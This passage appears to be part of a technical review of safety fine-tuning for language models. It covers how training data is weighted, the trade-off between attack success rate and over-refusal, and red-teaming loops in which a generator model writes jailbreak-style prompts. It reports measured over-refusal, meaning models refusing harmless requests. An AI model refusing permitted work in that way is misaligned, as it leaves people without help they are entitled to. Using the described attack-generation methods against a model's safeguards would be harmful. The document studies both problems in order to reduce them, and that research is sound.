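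The main dataset in the SEAL experiments had 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. The researchers ranked these examples, kept the top 80%, and used them to fine-tune Merlinite, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared its responses to safety prompts with those of a model fine-tuned on the full dataset. SEAL's win rate was 15.7 or 19.1 points above an even split, depending on which small model had learned the weights, compared with 5.0 points for a random 80%. But when the researchers kept only 20%, SEAL was 14.5 or 14.2 points above an even split and random selection was 15.2 points above. Training on a fifth of the data takes far fewer steps, which probably preserves most of the original safety training however the developer chooses the examples.

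Learning the weights took 14 or 20 hours on their hardware, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the full dataset. The weights can be reused for other models trained on the same data.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a successor called SOT, which uses a harmful set as well as a safe one. It represents every example by the internal state of a safe model at the last token, then chooses weights $w$ to solve

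$$\min_{w}\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w, Q) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w, M), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

$P_w$ is the weighted training data, $Q$ the safe set and $M$ the harmful set. The optimal transport distance OT is the smallest average distance that the examples in one set must move to match another. The weights therefore favour examples close to the safe set and far from the harmful one. SOT keeps the 80% of examples with the highest weights and uses the weights again in the training loss. It needs no extra training of the language model, only about 50 checked examples from the customer's task and 5,000 harmful examples from a public dataset.

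In the main test, 10% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. The table gives a judge's harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, for the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where lower is better.

| Selection | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.426 |
| Random 80% | 0.360 |
| SEAL | 0.361 |
| SOT | 0.197 |
| SOT without the harmful set | 0.224 |
| SOT without the safe set | 0.441 |
| SOT with a different harmful set | 0.194 |
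| SOT with a general safe set | 0.543 |

SEAL did no better than random selection in this test. SOT did much better, mostly because of the safe set. But when the researchers replaced the 50 examples from the customer's task with safe examples from BeaverTails, the model became more harmful than with no selection.

A plausible reason is that BeaverTails pairs alarming prompts with safe answers. The harmful training examples also begin with alarming prompts, so they may lie closer to this safe set than ordinary instructions do. The harmful set also came from BeaverTails, so the pull towards one set and the push away from the other may have partly cancelled out. The general safe set differed from the customer's task in a way that the distance measure did not separate from safety.

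SEAL could also lower the weight of refusals that the developer wants to teach. Its safe set in the main experiments consisted of 112,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and a model that fits such a set well may have a higher loss on refusals. A safe set made only of refusals would instead favour refusals, including the wedding photographer's mistaken refusal.

For refusal training, a trusted set therefore needs both harmful requests with safe answers and harmless requests that look alarming, in the styles that users and attackers write. Fifty examples were enough for SOT when they came from one customer's task, but fifty could not cover a dozen categories of harm in several styles each. Any kind of request missing from the set could lose its weight in training.

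## How the weights change what the model refuses

Upweighting hard harmful prompts should lower the attack success rate, but the target responses to these prompts are usually refusals, so the model may also start refusing harmless requests that look similar. In the most direct test of this, Gupta and colleagues trained the same models on either hard or randomly selected harmful prompts, with and without harmless prompts mixed in, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones.

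### Five training sets

The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues limited the harmful prompts to each model's eligible pool, the prompts that drew harmful responses in some rollouts but not all. Each prompt kept the same target in every set.

- *Hard* contains the pool sorted by harmful rate, highest first.
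- *Random* contains the same pool in random order.
- *Control* contains as many plain harmless prompts, each with an ordinary response from the model.
- *Hard-Mixed* alternates the prompts in Hard with adversarially framed benign prompts, which are harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, for example inside a role-play. Their targets are helpful answers.
- *Random-Mixed* does the same with the prompts in Random, using the same benign prompts in the same positions.

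They trained low-rank adapters on each set, ten prompts at a time, and tested the models halfway through. By then, Hard had covered the hardest half of the pool and Random had covered a random half. This took about 120 updates on the 8B model, or twice as many for the mixed sets. Judging from the published distribution, the average harmful rate was roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the random half. The difference is moderate because about half of the randomly selected prompts are also in the hardest half.

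The table gives percentages for the 8B model, then the 3B model. The ASR and the first refusal rate come from WildJailbreak's test prompts, and the second refusal rate comes from plain harmless prompts in WildGuardMix.

| Training | ASR | Refusal, adversarially framed benign | Refusal, plain benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 / 11.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 | 4.7 / 4.1 |
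| Hard | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| Random | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Most of the over-refusal came from training only on harmful prompts, regardless of which ones were chosen. On the 8B model, training on a random half of the prompts raised refusal of adversarially framed benign prompts by 56.2 points, and training on the hardest half instead added only 5.2 more. On the 3B model, the two selections performed almost the same, since both brought the attack success rate down to about 1% and left little room for improvement.

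Control shows that ordinary side effects of fine-tuning explain little of this over-refusal. However, it complicates the safety result for the 3B model. Training on plain harmless prompts lowered that model's ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, more than 40% of the drop that Hard achieved. The same training raised its ASR on ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, from 8.0% to 10.6%, so it did not make the model safer in general.

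In the mixed sets, the choice of harmful prompts mattered much more. Training on Random-Mixed raised the 8B model's refusal rate on adversarially framed benign prompts by 7.6 points, while training on Hard-Mixed raised it by 26.6. Compared with random selection, hard selection therefore raised refusal of these prompts by 19.0 points and lowered the ASR by 2.8. On the 3B model, it raised refusal by 13.8 points and lowered the ASR by 3.4.

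The refusal rates come from a test set of 210 benign prompts, and the standard error of these differences is just under 5 points. The choice of test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain either gap. On a second set of adversarially framed benign prompts, from WildGuardMix, the gaps were 11.4 and 18.0 points in the same direction.

### Whether mixed training is strictly better

Neither mixed nor pure training does at least as well as the other on both ASR and over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues claim that the mixed sets give a strictly better trade-off than the pure ones, "at a small ASR cost", but both mixed sets produced a higher ASR than both pure sets, so the trade-off is not strictly better.

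They also say the ASR stayed well below the original model's on all three safety benchmarks. This is wrong for WildGuardMix on the 8B model, where the ASR was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after Hard-Mixed and 4.4% after Random-Mixed.

The results support a weaker version of the claim, that mixing does better than splitting requests between the original model and the over-cautious one. If a developer sent 68% of requests to the 8B model trained on Hard and the rest to the original model, the combined ASR would be 5.1%, the same as for Hard-Mixed, but the refusal rate would be 64%, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. For the 3B model, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of 81%, compared with 66%.

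The developer's choice should depend on how much worse a harmful answer is than an unnecessary refusal. For each step, the table shows how many points the refusal rate rises for every point the ASR falls.

| Step | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| From no training to Random-Mixed | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| From Random-Mixed to Hard-Mixed | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| From Hard-Mixed to Hard | 11.6 | 10.3 |

Each further step towards safety causes more unnecessary refusals per harmful answer prevented. A developer whose chatbot serves fiction writers, who send many harmless role-plays, might stop at Random-Mixed. A developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as ten unnecessary refusals would choose Hard-Mixed for either model, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues tested only a one-to-one mixture, so a random selection with fewer benign prompts might match Hard-Mixed's ASR with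 fewer refusals.

Several features of the experiment limit these conclusions. Each result comes from a single training seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gaps would vary between runs. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family. Gupta and colleagues chose the halfway cutoff after looking at the distribution of harmful rates, although they justify it by the shape of that distribution, not by the test results.

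Prompt order is a more serious problem for the comparison of Hard with Random. The training program read Hard from the top without shuffling, and after a short warm-up the learning rate fell to half its peak by the cutoff. The hardest prompts therefore came first and got the largest updates, while the easiest prompts in the selection came last. Shuffling the hardest half would separate the effect of selection from the effect of order.

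Another weakness is that the same classifiers approved the targets and measured the final attack success rate. If they consistently miss one kind of harm, the model could learn it without raising that rate.

### Hard examples during task fine-tuning

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found, in *DataRx*, that hard safety examples lower the ASR more than easy ones. They studied the case where a developer fine-tunes a safe model for a task such as mathematics and adds a few safety examples to preserve its refusals. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and labelled a prompt easy if the model refused it and hard if the model answered unsafely. They then trained on either the easy or the hard prompts, with the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every prompt.

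Training on the hard prompts led to a lower attack success rate than training on the easy ones for all three models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). The target responses were identical, so better-written responses can't explain the difference. But the easy group contained only prompts that the model already refused, which makes it a weaker baseline than a random selection. The comparison also did not measure over-refusal.

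The full method replaces the two groups with a continuous score. For any prompt and response, let $R$ be the similarity of the model's internal state to its average state on 100 refusals, minus the similarity to its average state on 100 harmful answers, averaged over the layers. If $y_i$ is the target and $\hat y_i$ the model's own response, the score is

$$\mathrm{SAS}_i = R(x_i, y_i) - R(x_i, \hat y_i).$$

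A high score means the target is much more like a refusal than the model's current response. A harmful target gets a low score, which matters in a noisy dataset. Adding 1% of random examples from BeaverTails to the task data raised Llama's average ASR from 20.2% to 59.2%. Adding only refusals of harmful prompts, balanced by category, gave 27.9%, and DataRx gave 13.7%. Choosing balanced refusals, with no measure of hardness, therefore achieved about two-thirds of DataRx's improvement over random selection.

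The score can also favour flat refusals over responses that were already cautious. One of the top-ranked examples asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The paper describes the model's own response as containing harmful suggestions, but the printed excerpt only warns that defacing the monument is illegal and a bad idea. Training on such examples would replace warnings with refusals. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data during training on mathematics, a lower attack success rate generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest.

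### The total weight on refusals

A larger share of refusals in the training data can increase over-refusal even when examples aren't weighted by hardness. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. Of the four types of safety example tested, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The researchers also compared choosing these refusals at random with sampling them evenly across categories of harm. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark.

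| Examples added | Random | Refusals, balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Going from 50 to 250 balanced examples lowered the attack success rate by 35 points, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by 1.5. Over-refusal on XSTest kept rising with the number of examples, even when the added examples made the model little safer.

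Some refusals in the source dataset were questionable. In one example that Pham and colleagues print, the prompt asks for research on the laws about store robberies in Kentucky, and the target response is a lecture against robbery. Their classifier marks this as a refusal of a harmless request, even though the dataset presents all its responses as safe.

Upweighting also raises the total weight on refusals unless the developer compensates. In a mixture of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 500 refusals, the refusals have 2.4% of the weight. Multiplying the weight of the 100 hardest refusals by ten raises that share to 6.5%. A fair test of hard selection should keep the total weight on refusals fixed. The comparison of Hard with Random does this by using equal numbers of prompts.

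### Weights inside a response

A developer can also give more weight to particular tokens in a refusal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, did this to make models stop after they had begun a harmful answer. They put the first few tokens of a harmful answer after the prompt, at a randomly chosen length, and trained the model to continue with a refusal. Each token of the refusal has the weight

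$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 5,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi^*$ a model that DPO has already made safer. If the safer model gives the word "cannot" a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.005, the ratio is 100 and the weight is about 2.5. A word that both models consider equally likely has a weight of 1. The weights therefore favour the words at which the safer model turns towards a refusal.

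Zhao and colleagues tested their full method, which also lowers the probability of harmful answers, with and without token weights. Under attacks that force the response to begin with harmful words, the weights reduced the attack success rate from 5.5% to 3.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 0.9% to 0.5% for Gemma-2-2B. In conversations that lead up to the harmful request over several turns, they reduced it from 48.9% to 44.7% for Llama and from 52.5% to 34.7% for Gemma. The weights made almost no difference to an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt.

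On XSTest, token weights raised the refusal rate from 40.7% to 44.0% on both models. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the refusal rate on benign queries, but XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.4%, and 40.7% is not. All the published rates do fit the full set of 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe. On that set, a model that refused every unsafe prompt and no others would have a refusal rate of 44.4%. The increase amounts to 15 more refusals, and the table doesn't show whether they were mistakes.

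Zhao and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on refusal tokens may cause over-refusal. They cut the harmful answer at a random point, so what remains may be a harmless opening such as "Step 1". The model then learns to switch to a refusal after harmless words. Weights on examples make this worse because they multiply the weights on tokens. If a prompt has ten times the usual weight, the word "cannot" in the example above has 25 times the usual weight.

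### Stock refusals as outliers

The wording of the target responses may also affect how the model learns to refuse. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected responses from two chat models to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in more than 20% of the responses to harmful instructions, compared with about 1% of the responses to harmless ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

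They call such refusals outliers in the model's own output, meaning responses that are improbable under the original model and nearly the same for every prompt. The prompt itself may be typical and the refusal correct.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained on harmful prompts paired with either a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe response written for the particular prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them on new harmful prompts. Learning the fixed refusal therefore required only recognising a harmful prompt and reciting a sentence.

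They also measured the loss and the size of the gradient before training, using four harmful prompts.

| Target | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Fixed unrelated sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

These differences could distort the weights under any rule that uses the loss to measure hardness. With exponential weights at $\eta = 1$, an example with the fixed refusal would get about 250 times the weight of the same prompt with its own response. The rule would favor examples because of the target's style, not because the model handles the prompt badly. The effect is probably brief, since the model learns stock refusals quickly, but it would last throughout training if a developer computed the weights only once, before training began.

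Stock refusals also wore off faster when the Llama model was fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary instructions after safety training. The share of harmful prompts that drew harmful responses rose from 41.9% to 79.8% with stock refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% with targets that explained why each request was harmful. The explanatory targets were both longer and more specific, so the comparison doesn't show which property helped.

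However, better wording in the training targets did not reduce over-refusal. Just after safety training, the model refused 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on stock refusals and 9.6% when trained on explanatory targets. It also refused nearly the same share of the unsafe prompts, at 76.0% and 75.5%.

### Refusing the style

The models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment may have over-refused because they learned to refuse jailbreak-style wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a prompt as having two signals, its intent and its surface wording. If stock refusals always follow the same surface cues, the model may connect refusal with those cues and refuse harmless prompts that contain them. The paper offers this description as a way of thinking about training and does not claim that the model stores the two signals separately.

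A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $s$ be 1 if a prompt has the style of a jailbreak and $h$ be 1 if its intent is harmful, with both 0 otherwise. The log-odds of refusal are

$$z = b + u\,s + v\,h.$$

In the pure sets, every prompt has $s = 1$ and $h = 1$, so nothing in the data favours intent over style, and each update towards refusal raises $b$, $u$ and $v$ by the same amount. If each rises by 1, the log-odds of refusal go up by 3 for a harmful jailbreak, by 2 for an adversarially framed benign prompt and by 1 for a plain harmless prompt.

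Adding an adversarially framed benign prompt with a helpful answer changes this, because the update lowers $b$ and $u$ but doesn't change $v$. If the harmful and benign updates are the same size, $b$ and $u$ return to their starting values and only $v$ rises. The model can lower its loss on both examples only by responding to intent. Plain harmless prompts would lower $b$ but not $u$, so they can't correct a tendency to refuse prompts because of their style.

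The results fit this account only partly. If training had raised only $b$, making the model more likely to refuse every prompt, the increase in refusals of plain harmless prompts would determine the increase for adversarially framed ones. The table compares that prediction, which treats all prompts within a set as alike, with the observed refusal rates, in percent, on the two harmless sets from WildGuardMix. Before training, the 8B model refused 20.2% of the adversarially framed prompts and the 3B model refused 21.8%.

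| Training | 8B, predicted | 8B, observed | 3B, predicted | 3B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 72 | 80 | 86 | 94 |
| Random | 75 | 74 | 80 | 92 |
| Hard-Mixed | 47 | 51 | 55 | 73 |
| Random-Mixed | 52 | 40 | 45 | 55 |

In the pure runs, a general readiness to refuse can explain most of the over-refusal, and all of it on the 8B model with random selection. Refusal rates rose more in percentage terms on adversarially framed prompts, largely because those prompts started closer to the point where the model refuses.

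The mixed runs give better evidence that the models respond to a prompt's style. On the 8B model, the refusal rate was 4 points above the prediction with hard selection but 12 points below it with random selection. On the 3B model, it was 18 points above with hard selection and 9 above with random. On both models, hard selection added refusals specific to jailbreak-like prompts.

The experiment shows that harmful training prompts caused the over-refusal and that benign counterparts removed much of it. It also shows, for one seed, that hard selection increased refusal of adversarially framed benign prompts in the mixed runs. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the hardest prompts push the model towards refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions. This is plausible if harmful intent is hardest to detect in the hardest prompts, which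 would leave style as the easiest cue to learn. But nobody has measured whether the hardest prompts are more alike in style than the others.

Hard prompts may instead have larger gradients and push the model further towards refusal in general. If so, Hard-Mixed should also have caused more refusals of plain harmless prompts than Random-Mixed. It did on the 3B model (19.0% against 13.7%) but not on the 8B model (14.3% against 16.7%), so the results are inconclusive.

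The choice of benign prompts may matter too. Gupta and colleagues selected the harmful prompts for hardness but not the benign ones. They also dropped every benign prompt that the model refused four times out of four. The 8B model refused benign prompts 17.5% of the time on average. If it had refused each prompt at that rate, the filter would have removed about one in a thousand. It removed about 9%, so the worst cases of over-refusal never entered the training set. A developer could write helpful answers to those prompts and give them extra weight, as with hard harmful prompts.

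The most informative harmless counterpart to a harmful prompt would share its style and differ only in intent. For example, a prompt in which a ghost asks in rhyming couplets how to break into a neighbour's house could be paired with one that asks, also in couplets, how to bake bread. The two examples also need similar weights. If the harmful example has ten times the weight of the harmless one and the model can't tell them apart, its loss is lowest when it refuses 91% of requests in verse.

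## Collecting new failures in repeated rounds

Weights only change how much a model trains on requests already in the dataset. If the data contain no request in verse, no weighting rule will teach the model to handle one. A developer can instead search for new failures after each round of training and add them to the data, as A3's agent did. A round of this kind has five steps:

1. Generate test prompts, either with human writers or with a second language model, the generator.
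2. Sample the current model's responses and have a judge label them.
3. Write or select a safe target for each failure.
4. Retrain the model on the new examples along with earlier ones.
5. Repeat against the retrained model.

Like repeated reweighting, this loop focuses on what the model currently gets wrong. Reweighting a fixed dataset eventually puts the extra weight on examples the model can't fit, whereas the loop keeps adding new examples for as long as the generator can find new kinds of failure.

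Two studies differ on the benefits of training against a changing supply of prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained against a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfect on them but did not generalise to other benchmarks. Training the model and the attack generator together made the model more robust. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in *MAGIC* (2026), joint training reduced over-refusal but not harm. The jointly trained model complied with 95.6% of adversarially framed benign prompts, compared with 68.0% when only the chat model was trained. However, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 28.1%, compared with 2.8% when only the chat model was trained.

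### From human writers to a generator

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that continued short stories, with a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They collected examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote such continuations that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased these, and in the third, the contractors rewrote examples with the help of software. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

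They measured progress by how long a contractor took to find another failure. With the software, this time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Every classifier had the same number of training examples, so a larger dataset can't explain the difference. On ordinary story continuations, each classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, so a test on ordinary data would have shown no benefit from the extra rounds.

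The labels had to be checked. Contractors were supposed to submit only continuations they believed were injurious, but labellers agreed with them on just 46% of the training examples from the first round. Contractors also tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the more robust classifiers, so a search can drift towards ambiguous examples, as upweighting does. The researchers themselves found clear injuries that the classifiers missed, so the borderline cases were partly a result of how the contractors searched.

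*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing of prompts. It started with about 2,400 human-written prompts, 1,700 of them for training, and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with little safety training. In each round, a generator model wrote variations on prompts that had recently succeeded. One reward model scored the chat model's answers for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. Only answers that passed both thresholds became training targets, which excluded many flat refusals.

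When the chat model gave only one answer to a prompt and that answer was harmful, there was no safe answer to train it on. The failures therefore trained only the generator, while the chat model trained on similar prompts that it had answered well. Ge and colleagues partly worked around this by adding a safety instruction when they sampled answers in the first round, and by sampling several answers per prompt in the last round.

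The table shows the percentage of responses that the safety reward model considered unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human-written prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's harmful prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the generator | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

On the held-out prompts, the rate measured by the reward model fell by 85%, but the rate measured by human raters fell by only about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model had also selected the training targets, so the chat model probably learned some of the reward model's preferences along with safer behaviour. Helpfulness scores on a set of ordinary questions fell by 3–4% between the first round and the fourth.

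Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the generator no longer found enough failures to train on. A generator's success rate can fall because the model has become safer or because the generator has stopped producing new kinds of attack. Scores on the two human-written test sets suggest that the model did become safer, but they improved much less in the last round than scores on the generator's own prompts.

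### Two ways the loop narrows

The generator may keep finding one kind of failure. If requests in verse succeed, reinforcement learning rewards the generator for writing more verse, and the developer collects hundreds of near-copies while fraud and malware go untested. Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that diversity tends to collapse this way under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that favors outputs scoring above their group's average.

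The chat model may also forget earlier fixes. Once it handles requests in verse correctly, the generator stops producing them, so they disappear from the new training data. Several rounds later, the model may again explain how to open the neighbour's lock when asked in verse.

Diversity rewards address the first problem by rewarding the generator for prompts unlike its earlier ones. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises similar wording. Its generator had a diversity score of 0.588 with the penalty and 0.514 without it. Keeping the penalty but removing the repeated rounds against an improving model lowered the score to 0.156, so the improving model mattered more than the penalty. A score based on wording can also miss a collapse in diversity, because a generator can keep rephrasing the same trick.

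Replay addresses forgetting by storing old failures and mixing some of them into later training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, choose which to replay with the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the safety reward on stored prompt $i$, from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ sets how much to favour seldom-replayed prompts. Each replay overwrites $\bar r_i$, and the program deletes the prompt if the new value passes a threshold. One refusal is enough for that. A prompt that still draws a harmful response three times in four therefore has at least a 25% chance of deletion at its next test.

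### Rewarding new kinds of prompt

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems at once in *DACE*, which builds on the joint training in *MAGIC*. They divide prompts into a 120-cell grid of 12 risk categories by 10 styles. The generator first learns from worked examples to name its target cell before writing each prompt. Then, in each of ten rounds, the generator trains for 15 steps against a frozen chat model, and the chat model then trains for 15 steps against a frozen generator.

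The program keeps an archive $A$ of successful prompts and computes the entropy $H$ of their distribution over the cells, which is highest when every cell holds equally many. The coverage reward for a new prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(A\cup\{x\})-H(A)}{\max_b\,[H(A\cup\{x_b\})-H(A)]}\right),$$

where $x_b$ is an imaginary prompt in cell $b$. The denominator is the largest gain that any single prompt could bring. Without it, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew, because one prompt among thousands barely changes the entropy.

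Suppose a much smaller grid has four cells holding 70, 20, 9 and 1 prompts. A new prompt in those cells gets a coverage reward of 0, 0.22, 0.45 or 1, respectively. Rewording a prompt doesn't change this reward unless the new version belongs to another cell. In addition to its reward for success, the generator gets the whole coverage reward when the prompt succeeds and half of it when the prompt fails.

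The generator could label a prompt with a rare cell it doesn't belong to. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier relabel 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training. The classifier agreed with the generator on both category and style at least 94% of the time.

The grid leaves out sexual content because the judge marked too many harmless prompts in that category as unsafe. This avoids rewarding the generator for the judge's mistakes, but Tran and colleagues found that protection after safety training was weakest for adult content. The generator can still write sexual prompts, but it earns no coverage reward for them.

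### Estimating which old failures still succeed

For each stored prompt, DACE counts the tests in which it still drew a harmful response ($s$) and those in which it did not ($f$). The estimated chance of success is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any test. The table shows why a replay pool needs a prior. The last column gives the probability that a random draw from the resulting distribution exceeds 0.9.

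| Failures / trials | Raw rate | Estimate | Standard deviation | Draws above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 3 / 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 48 / 64 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.02% |

Ranking prompts by raw failure rate puts one that failed its only trial above one that failed 48 of 64, and it scores 3 failures in 4 trials the same as 48 in 64. The prior pulls estimates based on few trials towards one half and leaves those based on many trials almost unchanged.

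To choose what to replay, the program draws one random value from each prompt's distribution and takes the 32 prompts with the highest draws. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives uncertain prompts a chance to be tested again. With thousands of prompts, the top 32 draws will usually be very high, so the method strongly favours prompts with few tests. At the start of each round, the program also multiplies all counts by 0.9, because old tests were run on an earlier version of the model.

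A test consists of four responses and counts as a failure if any of them is harmful, so the estimated failure rate is higher than the harmful rate used earlier for single responses. If each response has a 25% chance of being harmful, the prompt fails about 68% of its tests. The program deletes a new prompt only after it passes two tests. A prompt with a 75% harmful rate would pass one test 0.4% of the time, so an accidental deletion is far less likely than under the rule that Wang and colleagues use.

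Most estimates probably rest on very little evidence. Ten rounds of 15 steps, with 32 prompts replayed at each step, allow 4,800 tests, barely more than one for each place in a pool of up to 4,000. Yu and colleagues report that the pool's average estimate stayed at about 0.6 to 0.7, which they take as a sign that replay kept confirming live threats. But a new prompt's estimate starts at 0.67, and decay alone would lower it only to 0.61 after five rounds, so a pool of prompts that were never retested would have a similar average.

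### Collecting over-refusals as well

Half of the 30,000 starting prompts in DACE's reinforcement learning are harmless. The generator rewrites these too, and succeeds when the chat model refuses them. The chat model gets one reward for safe output and another for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The loop therefore searches for over-refusals, including the kind that Gupta and colleagues removed when they filtered their benign prompts.

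Rewriting requests to find new failures relies on the rewrites preserving the original intent. If the generator turns a harmless request into a harmful one, a correct refusal looks like a failure and can enter the replay pool.

Compliance with harmless prompts stayed high for the main test model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 99.2% of adversarially framed benign prompts before training and 99.4% after, and its compliance on XSTest's harmless prompts remained at 94.0%. Llama-3.1-8B became slightly more cautious, with compliance falling from 99.2% to 96.0% on the adversarially framed prompts and from 90.8% to 89.4% on XSTest's.

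### Results under different judges

The ASR results depend heavily on the judge. The next table gives the percentage for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Judge | Before training | *MAGIC* | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, also used in training | 70.1 | 19.8 | 6.8 |
| WildGuard | 86.3 | 46.7 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 26.2 | 25.7 |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates in their main results come from scoring the model with the same judge used to train it. They maintain that the margin over *MAGIC* holds under other judges. On this benchmark, it holds with WildGuard, but with GPT-4o it shrinks from 13 points to half a point, which is within sampling error. With GPT-4o as the judge, DACE was still ahead on the other five measures of ASR, by 0.3 to 6 points.

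The model also did better against automated attacks not used in training. With GPT-4o as judge, the ASR averaged over five such attacks and the unmodified prompts was 4.3 points lower than with *MAGIC* on Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Multi-turn conversations, which lie outside the grid, remained a serious weakness. When a test program made ten attempts at each of 158 harmful goals, at least one attempt succeeded for 79.1% of the goals, compared with 94.9% before training and 85.4% with *MAGIC*.

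### Whether diversity and replay each help

The ablations remove one part of DACE at a time. All four versions below use the grid, and all figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The third column is the share of cells with at least one archived prompt at the end of training. The fourth is the ASR of prompts archived around step 100 when retested on the final model.

| Version | ASR, WildJailbreak | Cells covered | ASR, early prompts | Compliance, XSTest |
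|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.3 | not reported | not reported | 92.8 |
| Coverage reward only | 16.0 | 99.1 | 24.5 | 90.0 |
| Replay only | 15.0 | 34.7 | 9.4 | 92.4 |
| Both | 6.8 | 100 | 7.3 | 94.0 |

The coverage reward and replay both work as intended. Without the coverage reward, the generator leaves about two-thirds of the grid empty, and without replay, early prompts succeed more than three times as often. The two also seem to reinforce each other. Separately they lower the WildJailbreak ASR by 3.3 and 4.3 points, but together they lower it by 12.5, perhaps because replay is more useful when the pool contains many kinds of failure.

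The ablations ran each version only once and used Qwen3Guard to judge the WildJailbreak results. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for *MAGIC* and 0.7 for DACE, so the separate effects are fairly uncertain, but the combined effect is too large to be due to chance. Nobody has repeated the ablations with GPT-4o as the judge, and DACE and *MAGIC* scored almost the same on WildJailbreak when GPT-4o judged them.

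The coverage figures also exaggerate how evenly the generator spread its prompts across cells. In the last 15 steps, DACE's generator reached 88% of the cells and *MAGIC*'s reached 46%, but their entropies were nearly equal, at 3.46 and 3.38. Those entropies are equivalent to using about 32 and 29 cells equally, so DACE's generator used most of its cells rarely. Tests on four other models give better evidence of a collapse in *MAGIC*. Its prompts succeeded 43.9% of the time halfway through training and 14.3% at the end, while the success rate of DACE's prompts rose from 63.5% to 67.7%.

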